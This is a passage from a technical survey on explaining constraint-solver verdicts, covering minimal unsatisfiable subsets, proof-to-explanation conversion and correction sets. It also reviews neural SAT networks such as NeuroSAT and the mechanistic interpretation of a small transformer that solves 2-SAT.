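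Bogaerts and colleagues make this judgement with a cost function, which the designer has to supply. They tested the method on logic grid puzzles, in which the player works out from written clues who ordered which pasta with which sauce. Their function gave clues a high cost and previously derived facts a low one. The explanations of ten puzzles had between 83 and 122 steps each, and no step needed more than one clue.

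Some steps were still hard to follow, so the program could expand each one into a short argument by contradiction. For example, to show that the farfalle does not cost $8, the program assumes that it does and derives a contradiction in small steps. But computing a full explanation of one puzzle took between 15 minutes and a few hours.

### Turning a proof into an explanation

The method is slow because it searches for MUSes again at every step. Bleukx and colleagues instead start from the proof that the solver has already produced.

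Bleukx and colleagues first define a common format for proofs and explanations, called an abstract proof, which is a list of steps (R, C) where the constraints C follow from the reasons R. Every reason comes from the original problem or an earlier step, and the last step derives a contradiction. In a solver's log, C is a clause and R contains the solver's constraints or earlier clauses. In an explanation, C may contain only facts about single variables, and R only such facts and the user's own constraints. They impose these restrictions one at a time, keeping every step valid.

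One of their examples is a scheduling problem with four tasks, each of which must start between hour 0 and hour 6. Tasks a (three hours) and c (four hours) share machine 1. Tasks b (four hours) and d (five hours) share machine 2. Task b has to wait until a is finished, and d until c is finished. The solver proves in 14 steps that no schedule meets all these conditions.

The conversion starts by removing the auxiliary variables, one of which stands for "a runs before c". The program deletes every step that derives something about such a variable and gives that step's reasons to any later step that relied on it. It then replaces the solver's constraints with the user's. For example, "If a runs before c, then a + 3 ≤ c" becomes "a and c may not overlap on machine 1". This is safe because the user's rule is at least as strong as the fragment it replaces. The auxiliary variables must be removed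 first because the user's rule implies nothing about them.

Next, the program removes steps that no later step uses. It also deletes clauses about more than one variable, again passing on their reasons. Five steps remain. The first four derive that a starts by hour 3, b starts at hour 3 or later, c also starts at hour 3 or later, and d starts by hour 1. The fifth derives a contradiction, because d has to wait for c.

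The last operation minimises the reasons. Working backwards from the contradiction, the program computes a MUS for each step to find out which reasons it really needs. The final step does not need the fact that d starts by hour 1. If c starts at hour 3 or later, d cannot start before hour 7, which is already too late. The two steps about machine 2 then serve no purpose, and this explanation is left:

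1. Task b starts at hour 6 at the latest and has to wait three hours for a, so a starts at hour 3 at the latest.
2. Task c takes four hours, so it does not fit in before a on machine 1. It has to follow a, and starts at hour 3 at the earliest.
3. Task d has to wait four hours for c, so it cannot start before hour 7.

The explanation does not include the constraint that b and d share a machine, so a planner can tell that buying another machine for one of them would not help.

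In this final operation, the program can choose the reasons for a step either from those already listed for it (local minimisation) or from all the user's constraints and all earlier facts (global minimisation). Bleukx and colleagues compared these variants with an earlier method that builds explanations step by step. They used 100 Sudokus with one wrong entry, 100 scheduling problems with too tight a deadline, and 102 example models with a deliberately added programming error. The table gives the average number of steps, followed by the average number of the user's constraints in the hardest step.

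| Method | Sudoku | Scheduling | Faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming only | 85.9 / 7.5 | 24.3 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 3.5 |
| Trimming and global minimisation | 62.6 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.0 |
| Earlier step-by-step method | 37.2 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 7.3 / 1.4 |

The headline speed-up comes from trimming alone, which was about 100 times faster than the earlier method on the Sudoku and scheduling problems but gave the worst explanations, with those for scheduling more than ten times as long. Even the slowest variant was at least ten times faster than the earlier method. Global minimisation made the scheduling explanations almost as short as the earlier method's, but the Sudoku explanations were still about two thirds longer. The averages for the faulty models cover only 73 of the 102, because the earlier method ran out of time or memory on the other 29.

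The test problems were all small because the earlier method had to handle them too. Nobody yet knows whether the new method's explanations stay readable for a rota covering a whole hospital.

### Choosing among true explanations

Some conflicts involve many rules. Espasa and colleagues wrote a program, Demystify, that explains puzzles using small MUSes. They found that some of the hardest techniques in Sudoku guides need up to 56 constraints. The deletion algorithm could spend a long time on sets of more than 300 constraints even when the puzzle contained a much smaller MUS, so they developed a randomised search for small MUSes.

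The size of an explanation also depends on how the rules are written. If "all digits in a row differ" counts as one constraint, easy and very difficult deductions within a row both have size one. Espasa and colleagues therefore split that rule into small constraints, such as "these two cells cannot both be 6" and "at least one cell in this row must be 6". They count only constraints, not known digits. By that count, the first explanation of the 6 in row 7 has size one and the second has size seven, so the first is now smaller.

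There are often several true explanations, and whoever chooses which one to give also chooses what looks like the obstacle. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes two delivery trucks with limited fuel and a list of 11 wishes that contains ten minimal conflicts. One wish, that the red truck avoid a certain road, conflicts separately with carrying two particular packages in the same truck, with delivering another package to the post office, and with a third combination of wishes.

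The choice of explanation can mislead people even though every candidate is true. In the rota with Ana on leave, a manager who sees only the conflict involving Ana's leave may cancel it, then find that there is still no rota. A list of corrections would have shown the manager that cancelling the leave is not enough. A minimal correction subset is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, with no unnecessary removals. This rota has four. The manager can drop (a or b), drop (a or not b), or cancel the leave and drop either of the rules about Carla.

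A correction has to remove at least one constraint from every conflict (MUS). The number of conflicts can grow exponentially, and so can the number of corrections. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports 224 conflicts and 313 corrections for a planning task with 19 goals. No user will read them all, so a person or a program has to select which ones to show.

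Foschini and colleagues let users' preferences guide the selection of explanations. Thirty people repeatedly chose between two explanations of a Sudoku step, and a program adjusted the weights in its cost function accordingly. After ten choices, participants still preferred the smallest explanation to the learned one, by 52 to 25 per cent. After 50, they preferred the learned one, by 73 to 13 per cent. This is good evidence that people do not simply want the smallest explanation, but the study did not test how well they understood the explanations.

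### Do the explanations help people?

Espasa and colleagues compared Demystify's steps with published guides to a range of puzzles. On average, 89 per cent of the steps matched the guides' reasoning. For classic Sudoku, 69 per cent matched for basic and tough techniques and 41 per cent for the hardest, partly because Demystify often found a different and sometimes simpler argument. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), a study of planning problems, 94.8 per cent of 39 respondents preferred a concise explanation to a list of failed plans.

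Experiments in which people have to use the explanations are more informative. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) ran one with 100 people in each of three planning domains, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. Participants who could ask about conflicts found better trade-offs between competing wishes than those who could not.

The wording of an explanation seems to matter less than one might expect. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon, with more activities than would fit. One group chose from fixed questions and received answers in standard sentences. The other could type any question, and a language model put the computed conflicts into words. The groups' average scores were 20.5 and 20.8 out of 27, which is not a significant difference. The second group still rated the explanations as more helpful, so ratings are evidently a poor substitute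 for measuring performance. The participants were lay people with invented preferences, and a head nurse with a real rota may behave differently.

### Valid explanations that are not faithful

The three-step explanation of the scheduling problem does not describe how the solver reached its verdict. The solver took 14 steps, some of them about machine 2. The conversion kept a few of the solver's intermediate facts but changed the reasons for them. The method of Bogaerts and colleagues reflects the search even less, because it does not depend on how the solver works. Neither method therefore aims to give a faithful explanation.

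This is not a defect for the planner's question. The rules determine whether a schedule exists, and a valid argument that none exists is enough, whoever found it. A mathematician doesn't deceive anyone by publishing a tidy proof that leaves out her detours. The solver's own route is also partly accidental, because it can depend on the order of the clauses in the file.

The counting program in the first section was different, because a reader who took its explanation as faithful would have expected too much of its next answer. A step-wise explanation doesn't guarantee that the solver's next answer will be correct either, but that answer will come with its own explanation, which can't be valid if the answer is wrong.

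Faithfulness does matter to an engineer who is debugging a solver, and it also matters when the rules leave the solver a choice.

Without its fourth clause, F allows two rotas, which differ only in whether Ben works. Suppose the solver returns the rota with Ben because it happens to try "true" before "false". The program can give Ana and Carla valid explanations of why they must work, but it can't give Ben one, because assuming that he stays at home causes no conflict and so there is no MUS to extract.

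*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers such questions for problems where some solutions are better than others. A student might ask why a degree plan includes a course on cybersecurity instead of one on computational finance. The program adds the student's alternative as a constraint and looks for a conflict that rules out a better plan containing it. A language model then explains the conflict in prose, making fewer errors than a model that has to explain the plan without being given the conflict.

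The method also gives Ben no reason for his shift if the hospital has no preference between the two rotas. He got the shift because of the order in which the solver tried the values, and Bogaerts and colleagues leave explaining such search choices to future work. The hospital can still truthfully tell him that no rule requires him to work on Monday, and show him the rota in which he has the day off.

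## NeuroSAT, a network trained to judge satisfiability

NeuroSAT is a neural network that Selsam and colleagues trained in 2018 to label formulas "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". It was never a practical solver, and later networks outperform it, but many of them borrow its design. It usually provides a solution that anyone can check when it answers "satisfiable", but it gives no evidence for its "unsatisfiable" answers, about a fifth of which are wrong.

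### From a formula to a verdict

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a node for every clause and every literal, so a and not a have separate nodes. One type of line joins each clause to its literals, and another joins each literal to its negation. The graph of F has six literal nodes, four clause nodes, eight lines of the first type and three of the second.

Each node has a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with one vector, and all clauses start with another. The network then updates the vectors in rounds, using messages, which are lists of numbers that small networks calculate from the vectors. In each round, it first updates each clause's vector using the old vector and the sum of the messages from the clause's literals. It then updates each literal's vector using the messages from its clauses and the vector of its negation. All literals share one set of weights and all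 clauses share another, so NeuroSAT can process formulas of any size. Shuffling the clauses, which greatly slowed CaDiCaL, does not affect NeuroSAT.

After 26 rounds, another small network turns each literal's vector into a single number, the literal's vote. The average vote decides the verdict.

The training formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in the nearly identical pairs described in the first section, each formula labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. To make a pair, Selsam and colleagues added random clauses until no solution was left, then negated one literal in the last clause. Every solution of the earlier clauses made all the literals in that last clause false, so negating one of them made those solutions satisfy the whole formula. A formula with 40 variables has about a thousand literals, and only one differs between the two formulas in a pair.

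### Finding solutions in the activations

On new problems with 40 variables, half of them satisfiable, NeuroSAT was right 85 per cent of the time. It classified 96 per cent of the unsatisfiable problems correctly, but only 73 per cent of the satisfiable ones.

The votes suggest why. In the first rounds, almost every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable". If the formula is satisfiable and the network classifies it correctly, the votes suddenly switch to a strong "satisfiable" and stay there. Otherwise the weak "unsatisfiable" votes continue for as long as the network runs. Selsam and colleagues concluded that NeuroSAT searches for a solution and votes "satisfiable" only once it has found one.

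The solution itself can be decoded from the literals' vectors, which separate into two clusters when the votes switch. A standard clustering program finds the two centres. For each variable x, the decoder checks whether x is nearer the first centre and its negation nearer the second, or the reverse, and so sorts the literals into two groups. Either group could stand for "true", so the decoder tries both.

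The satisfiable version of F from the first section ends in (a or not c). Suppose a and c fall into one group and their negations into the other. Making a and c true satisfies every clause, whatever b is. Making them false violates one of the first two clauses, so the decoder discards that assignment.

This procedure recovered a solution, and with it a full certificate, for 70 per cent of the satisfiable problems.

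NeuroSAT also solved problems unlike those it was trained on. It found solutions for 25 per cent of the satisfiable problems with 200 variables when it ran for four times as many rounds as in training, and for under 10 per cent without the extra rounds. Selsam and colleagues translated colouring and other problems about small graphs into SAT, and decoded solutions from the network for 85 per cent of the 4,888 satisfiable ones. A network that had only learned the statistics of its training formulas would be unlikely to do this.

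### False "unsatisfiable" verdicts

The 96 per cent accuracy on unsatisfiable problems overstates how well NeuroSAT recognises them, because it answers "unsatisfiable" by default. Given 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable problems, it would answer "satisfiable" about 77 times, with 4 errors, and "unsatisfiable" about 123 times, with 27 errors (22 per cent). A user who insists on seeing a solution will catch the 4 errors, because no assignment can pass the check. Nothing in the output distinguishes the 27 false "unsatisfiable" answers from the 96 true ones, so a hospital that relied on them might stop looking for a staff rota when a workable one exists.

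Some errors are unavoidable for a network of this design, as Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) show in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*. In terms of the rota, their example has three rules, each of which takes two clauses to write down:

- Ana and Carla work together or not at all.
- Exactly one of Ana and Ben works.
- Exactly one of Ben and Carla works.

Ana and Carla can work, or Ben can work alone. If the last rule instead requires Ben and Carla to work together or not at all, Ana has to work whenever Ben does. The second rule forbids this, so no rota satisfies all the rules. In both versions, every clause has two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. Because all literals also start with the same vector, they receive the same messages in every round and their vectors stay identical. NeuroSAT must therefore give both formulas the same verdict, which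 is wrong for one of them.

Some later networks break this tie by giving each literal a random starting vector. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that without such a device, even much more powerful graph networks cannot judge every formula correctly. For every level of a standard scale of such networks' power, there is a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula that no network at that level can tell apart.

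They also examined 448 satisfiable formulas from SAT competitions. For each, they forced all literals that a network like NeuroSAT cannot tell apart to take the same value, then used an ordinary solver to check whether the formula still had a solution. Only 234 of the formulas did. Random formulas almost always still had one, so this inability to tell literals apart probably explains few of NeuroSAT's errors on the problems above.

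### NeuroUNSAT finds the conflict but does not prove it

Selsam and colleagues trained the same design on a second collection of formulas, in which each unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions of three to nine clauses. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, judged every test formula correctly. In 98 per cent of cases the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster, so a program can use the clusters to locate the contradiction.

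That is useful, much like a pointer to a minimal unsatisfiable subset, but it does not prove that the clauses concerned conflict. When there are only a few such clauses, a complete solver can prove this quickly, and its log is then the certificate. If the solver finds that those clauses can all be satisfied together, the formula may still be unsatisfiable for another reason.

NeuroUNSAT's perfect score is also little evidence that it would work on other formulas. Selsam and colleagues suspect that it memorised the three contradictions, and they did not expect it to recognise others. Researchers have continued to train networks to predict such conflicts, for example in *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026). A later section describes networks trained to write out a resolution proof.

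### Design, size and repeated attempts

*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) compared several descendants of NeuroSAT. Some had a node for each literal, while others had one for each variable and marked the edges positive or negative. The researchers tested a simple and a more elaborate rule for updating the vectors. They trained the networks using the satisfiability verdict alone, a known solution, or a penalty for clauses the network's answer left unsatisfied.

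The best combination was one node per variable, the simple update rule and training on known solutions. It solved 68.8 per cent of the satisfiable problems with 40 variables. With one node per literal and everything else unchanged, the figure fell to 48.6 per cent. Networks trained only on verdicts reached between 52 and 59 per cent when the researchers decoded their vectors by clustering.

Many formulas have several solutions, so training on one known solution penalises the network for finding a different one. Mojžíšek and colleagues therefore used a MaxSAT solver during training to compute the solution closest to the network's current guess. When they trained on satisfiable formulas only, this raised the share of solved problems from 68.2 to 76 per cent at 40 variables, and from 47.4 to 59.6 per cent at 100.

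The next table shows how two networks trained in this way performed on larger problems, with at most 100 rounds per problem. "Solved" is the percentage of satisfiable problems for which the network found a solution. "Correct" is the percentage of all problems, half of them unsatisfiable, that the network judged correctly.

| Variables in test problem | Trained on up to 40: solved | Correct | Trained on up to 100: solved | Correct |
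|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| 100 | 48.3 | 74.2 | 58.7 | 79.3 |
| 200 | 17.0 | 58.5 | 68.2 | 83.0 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 68.2 |

Training on larger problems clearly helps, although it is odd that the second network did better at 200 variables than at 100.

The "correct" columns are misleading on their own. Mojžíšek and colleagues count every failure to find a solution as a verdict of "unsatisfiable", so the network automatically gets every unsatisfiable problem right. At 400 variables, the first network finds almost no solutions but still scores 51.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always answering "unsatisfiable". About half of the network's "unsatisfiable" verdicts at that size are false.

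Repeated attempts reduce these errors because the networks start from random vectors, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. On 40-variable problems, the share of correct verdicts rose from 84 per cent with one attempt of 25 rounds to 93 per cent with five attempts of 125 rounds. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) had reported a similar effect in a smaller version of NeuroSAT, which solved 80 per cent of the satisfiable problems with one attempt and 89.1 per cent with 32.

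Almost 11 per cent of the formulas remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Almost none would have if each attempt had an independent 80 per cent chance of success on every formula, so the network fails on some formulas nearly every time. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a formula has no solution, and never proves it.

### Successors that check their own work

Classical methods still beat these networks on hard random problems. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) tested both on formulas with up to 256 variables in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. A version of NeuroSAT solved 84 per cent of the satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause and 48 per cent of those with four. The best classical program, which repeatedly picks a violated clause at random and considers flipping one of its variables, solved 99.98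 and 95 per cent. It was also more than six times as fast at 1,024 variables.

Skenderi and colleagues score only solutions, not yes-or-no answers. They cite earlier work in which networks predicted that a graph could be coloured with fewer colours than it needed. Requiring a valid colouring for credit would have exposed the error.

Some networks benefit from checking clauses while they run. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues, 2021) introduces QuerySAT, a network that proposes trial assignments in every round and receives a score for each clause. After 4,096 rounds, QuerySAT had solved 99 per cent of satisfiable random formulas with up to 200 variables, compared with 51 per cent for a descendant of NeuroSAT.

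In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) describe a network with 65,000 weights, less than a sixth as many as NeuroSAT. One version fixes the values of variables step by step, tests the clauses as it goes, and restarts when its choices conflict. It solved 99.7 per cent of satisfiable problems with 10 to 40 variables, where NeuroSAT solved 79.8 per cent. With 40 to 200 variables, the figures were 72.5 and 37.3 per cent. With 200 to 400 variables, they fell to 12.3 and 5.2 per cent, while another version of the new network, which does not test clauses, solved 26.7 per cent with 64 attempts per problem.

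The version that tests clauses returns either a correct solution or a timeout. A timeout amounts to answering UNKNOWN, which the SAT Competition also allows. This version never wrongly reports "unsatisfiable", but only because it no longer gives that verdict. A hospital that gets a timeout still has to run a complete solver to find out whether a rota exists.

### Does the network solve a relaxed problem?

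Hůla et al. and Mojžíšek et al. propose that, between the first round and the last, these networks solve a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The relaxation allows variables to take values between true and false, so a program can improve a poor answer gradually and round each value to true or false at the end.

The relaxation they have in mind is a semidefinite program. To set it up, write 1 for true and −1 for false. The clause (a or b) then gets the score

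(3 + a + b − ab)/4

which is 0 if both variables are false and 1 otherwise. Next, replace each variable by an arrow of length one in a space with many dimensions, and add one more arrow, t, for "true". In the score, a becomes the inner product of the arrows a and t, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The product ab becomes the inner product of the arrows a and b. A solver turns the arrows to make the total score as high as possible, then sets a variable to true if its arrow points towards t rather than away from it. With two literals per clause, a randomised way of rounding satisfies, on average, at least 87.8 per cent of the largest number of clauses that can hold together.

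If a formula is satisfiable, the arrows tend to form two well-separated groups, much as NeuroSAT's vectors do. Hůla and colleagues tested the comparison in three ways:

- They removed the votes and judged each formula only by how cleanly its literals separated into two clusters. Accuracy stayed at 85 per cent.
- They averaged the vectors of all literals that turned out true, across many formulas, and did the same for false ones. True literals lay close to the first average and far from the second, so the network uses roughly the same region for "true" in every formula.
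- On several hundred formulas with at most two literals per clause, they computed the semidefinite score from the network's vectors after each round. It rose, but stayed below the value that a real semidefinite solver reached.

The remaining gap may be partly due to the measurement. NeuroSAT has no vector for "true", so Hůla and colleagues had to estimate one. When they continued the optimisation from the network's final vectors, the gap closed in most cases, and the largest changes involved the estimated vector.

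Unsatisfiable formulas provide some of the best evidence. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained a network only to judge whether formulas were satisfiable, so it was never rewarded for finding assignments that nearly satisfied them. Yet the assignments they decoded from it for unsatisfiable formulas violated an average of 2.6 of about 228 clauses, compared with 21 for random assignments.

There is also theoretical support. According to Mojžíšek and colleagues, *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Karalias and colleagues, 2023) showed that message passing can carry out this kind of optimisation, though that does not establish that a trained network does so.

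A rising score is weak evidence that the networks solve a semidefinite program, because an algorithm that flips one variable at a time would usually raise it too. A semidefinite program also has no local optima worse than the best solution, so a solver could not get stuck at one. Mojžíšek and colleagues saw their networks get stuck, and concluded that the networks must be optimising something else. It is fair to describe the networks' behaviour as similar to a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT, but calling them semidefinite solvers would claim too much.

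Even a perfect match would not make the network's "unsatisfiable" a proof. The relaxation proves that F is unsatisfiable because it gives an upper limit on the score. In the sum of the four clauses' scores, everything cancels except the constants, so the total is 3 for every choice of arrows, and a solution would score 4. NeuroSAT gives no such limit. It only stops at some score, and a better one may exist.

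The account explains why extra rounds help, why different starting vectors lead to different solutions, and why the network settles once it has found one. It explains much less about single answers than about the general method. If NeuroSAT misses a rota, it may well be true that it got stuck, but the same could be said of every other miss, and it doesn't show an engineer what to repair. To predict which formulas the network will miss, researchers would need to know what the updates calculate, and Hůla and colleagues write that the precise mechanism is still to be determined.

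## A small transformer whose method was recovered

Researchers have recovered most of the method used by a network that is smaller than NeuroSAT and has an easier task. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on formulas in which every clause has two literals. They concluded that it tests a formula against every possible assignment, as in a truth table. They also proposed four tests, which they call axioms, for judging whether such an account of a network is right.

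### Reading a formula as text

Formulas with two literals per clause, such as F, are called 2-SAT problems. This network accepts only those with ten clauses and at most five variables, and it returns only a verdict on whether the formula is satisfiable. Palumbo and colleagues generated two million of these formulas at random, half of them satisfiable, and labelled them with Z3, an ordinary solver. After training on 60 per cent of the formulas, the network judged 99.76 per cent of the others correctly.

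The network receives each formula as a line of symbols. A clause consists of an opening bracket, two literals and a closing bracket, and a colon follows the last clause. The network then predicts the next symbol, s for "satisfiable" or u for "unsatisfiable".

Each symbol has a vector of 128 numbers, which two blocks update in turn. In each block, attention first adds to each symbol's vector a weighted mixture of information from that symbol and the ones before it. The block then passes each vector through 512 neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, or zero if the sum is negative. After the second block, the colon's vector determines the verdict.

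In the first block, the second literal of each clause draws mainly on itself and on the first literal, so its vector can represent the whole clause. In the second block, the colon draws mainly on the second literals of the ten clauses. Palumbo and colleagues therefore proposed that the first block splits the text into clauses and the second block evaluates them.

### Thirty-four neurons and a truth table

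Only 34 of the 512 neurons in the second block noticeably affect the verdict, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". If they all stay inactive, the network answers "unsatisfiable", which was also NeuroSAT's default. An activation above 2 in any one of them is enough to change the verdict to "satisfiable".

Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and each of the 34 neurons responds mainly to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. Neuron 29, for example, tends to be active if the formula holds with the second and third variables true and the other three false.

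A neuron can test an assignment by starting from a positive value and subtracting a large amount for each clause that the assignment makes false. If the result is still positive, the assignment satisfies every clause. Palumbo and colleagues show that, with suitable weights, the second block would carry out this test.

F has three variables and therefore eight assignments. In this table, TFT means that a is true, b false and c true.

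| Assignments | Clause that fails in F | Clause that fails if the last one is (a or not c) |
|---|---|---|
| FFF, FFT | (a or b) | (a or b) |
| FTF, FTT | (a or not b) | (a or not b) |
| TFF, TTF | (not a or c) | (not a or c) |
| TFT, TTT | (not a or not c) | none |

In a network with one neuron for each assignment, all eight neurons would stay inactive on F, and the network would answer "unsatisfiable". On the altered formula, the neurons for TFT and TTT would become active, and the network would answer "satisfiable".

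The real neurons are less tidy, so Palumbo and colleagues described them in two ways. The simpler description gives each neuron a list of up to three assignments and predicts that the neuron will be active if at least one of them satisfies the formula. An assignment goes on the list if the neuron's average activation is above 0.5 on the formulas that the assignment satisfies. The other description is a small decision tree, trained to use the formula's truth values under all 32 assignments to predict whether the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. Trees can include exceptions. For neuron 29, the list contains only FTTFF, while the tree also requires that neither FFFFT nor TTTTT satisfies the formula.

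### Four tests of an account

The full account has three steps. The first splits the text into clauses, the second works out which of the 34 neurons are active, and the third answers "satisfiable" if any are active. Palumbo and colleagues divide the network at the same points, so each step can be compared with the corresponding part of the network.

The comparison needs translations in both directions, because the network computes with vectors and the account with clauses and truth values. A function α turns activations into symbols, much as a probe does, and a function γ turns symbols into activations. For a formula x, let t(x) be the network's verdict, Tᵢ(x) its activations after part i, and Hᵢ(x) the account's result after step i. Let hᵢ be step i on its own, and Rᵢ the remainder of the network after part i. The four axioms are:

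- **Prefix equivalence**, αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x). If the account runs from the beginning, its result after each step matches the network's state.
- **Component equivalence**, αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))). Each step matches the network if it starts from the network's own previous state.
- **Prefix replaceability**, Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) = t(x). The verdict stays the same if the account replaces the network up to part i.
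- **Component replaceability**, Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) = t(x). The verdict stays the same if the account replaces only part i.

Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for formulas drawn from a given distribution. To estimate the error rate ε, Palumbo and colleagues counted mismatches on 80,000 new formulas, half of them satisfiable. They report a cautious upper limit (the Clopper-Pearson limit at 95 per cent confidence) instead of the observed rate. For example, they found no mismatches for the splitting step, so the limit is the ε at which 80,000 matches in a row would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − ε)^80,000 = 0.05 gives ε = 0.0000374.

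The prefix tests are necessary because errors can build up from one step to the next. To demonstrate this, Palumbo and colleagues gave each clause from the account's first step a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a random clause, which affects almost 10 per cent of ten-clause formulas. The component scores for the later steps did not change, because those steps start from the network's own state. The prefix scores got worse, and with the trees, the error rate for the final verdict rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

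For the first two steps, the prefix and component tests gave the same results:

| Step | Error rate for the internal state | Error rate for the verdict after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into clauses | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 |
| Neurons, described by trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Neurons, described by lists | 0.309 | 0.0029 |

The first row shows why a perfect match of states is not enough. Every clause can be recovered from the first block's vectors, but replacing each of those vectors with a standard one for its clause changes about 4 per cent of the verdicts. The original vectors evidently contain other information that the second block uses.

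The third step closely matches the network. When applied to the network's own neurons, the rule "satisfiable if any activation exceeds 0.5" disagrees with the network on about 0.4 per cent of formulas.

### Why the worse description predicts the verdict better

The lists describe the neurons less accurately than the trees do (an error rate of 0.309 against 0.182), but they predict the verdict better (0.0029 against 0.0128). This is because the 34 lists together contain all 32 assignments, so answering "satisfiable" whenever a listed assignment works is an exact test of satisfiability. This test disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong, about 0.24 per cent of the time. Z3 would agree with the network just as often, although it works quite differently.

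None of the trees predicts activity merely because TFTFF or TTTFT satisfies the formula. If one of these assignments is a formula's only solution, the tree-based account gives the wrong answer, "unsatisfiable", but the average response of the network's neurons to such formulas is strong enough for the answer "satisfiable".

An auditor should therefore choose an account of the mechanism by its internal scores rather than by how well it predicts the output. Suppose the network told a hospital that no rota existed when there was one, and she wants to know why. The account based on lists never makes a mistake, so it cannot reproduce this one. The account based on trees does make mistakes, but most of them are on formulas that the network judges correctly. She cannot use either account to predict which formulas the network will miss. The trees also fall short on the internal scores, getting at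 least one of the 34 neurons wrong for about 18 per cent of formulas.

Both descriptions also simplify how the neurons work together. They treat a single active neuron as enough to settle the verdict, although the network may need to add up several moderately active ones. When Palumbo and colleagues put the descriptions' predictions into the network, they therefore set each active neuron to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. Without this increase, substituting the predictions changed about 25 per cent of verdicts with the trees and 13.5 per cent with the lists.

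Choosing between accounts is also difficult for larger networks. Researchers often explain a language model's behaviour by a circuit, a small set of its components and connections. They score the circuit by replacing the signals outside it and measuring how closely the output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by four search methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of the pairs, depending on the method, a standard score favoured the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

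### What the recovered method is good for

Palumbo and colleagues' error rates are all averages over random formulas. For each of the 34 neurons, they could find a formula that should activate it according to the average behaviour but does not activate it enough. The account therefore cannot guarantee the verdict on any given formula. The error rates may also differ for formulas from another source, such as real rotas. Testing every input is infeasible because there are more than 10^18 ways to write ten such clauses.

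*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The proofs use an account of the mechanism inside the transformers, and more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. A proven bound is stronger than a statistical estimate, but a proof that a network is right 99 per cent of the time does not identify which answers are wrong.

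In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits in image networks whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every input in a region around a given image. This guarantee is closer to what an auditor needs. Circuits chosen by sampling could lose this agreement after tiny changes to the image.

The gap is still large for language models. Researchers usually interpret these models through a second, simpler network trained to imitate part of the first. Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that replacing one word with a synonym could change more than half of the 20 most active features in such an interpretation of GPT-2, an early language model. Some of this may reflect a real change in GPT-2, which predicted a different next word for 21 per cent of these rewordings. The paper also proves limits on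 how far the imitation can depart from the original, and reports that the imitation became less faithful in later layers.

Knowing the 2-SAT network's method is mainly useful in practice for predicting how it will handle larger problems. A truth table doubles in size with each additional variable, so five variables need 32 rows, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. An engineer who knows the method can predict that adding a few neurons will not make the network work for a large hospital, but could not tell this from its 99.76 per cent accuracy.

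A much faster method for 2-SAT treats each clause as a pair of implications. In F, (a or b) means that if Ana stays at home, Ben works, and (a or not b) means that if Ben works, so does Ana. So if Ana stays at home, she works. The other two clauses imply in the same way that if Ana works, she stays at home. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when chains of implications lead from some variable to its negation and back. A program can check for such chains in time proportional to the length of the formula, and the chains it finds are both a certificate and an explanation.

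The network may have missed this method because following chains, which amounts to checking whether two points in a graph are connected, is hard for a small transformer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), a one-layer transformer learned a real algorithm for this when connected points in its training graphs were at most three steps apart. When the limit was four, it began to rely on a heuristic for the graphs beyond its capacity. But the truth table may also have been easier to learn, because there were only 32 assignments to test.

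### Which inputs fix a single verdict

Another way to explain a network is to take one of its predictions and ask which parts of the input were enough to produce it. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls the answer an abductive explanation. Suppose a network κ receives an input v with features v₁ to vₘ and returns κ(v). A set X of features fixes the output if the following holds for every possible input x:

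if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

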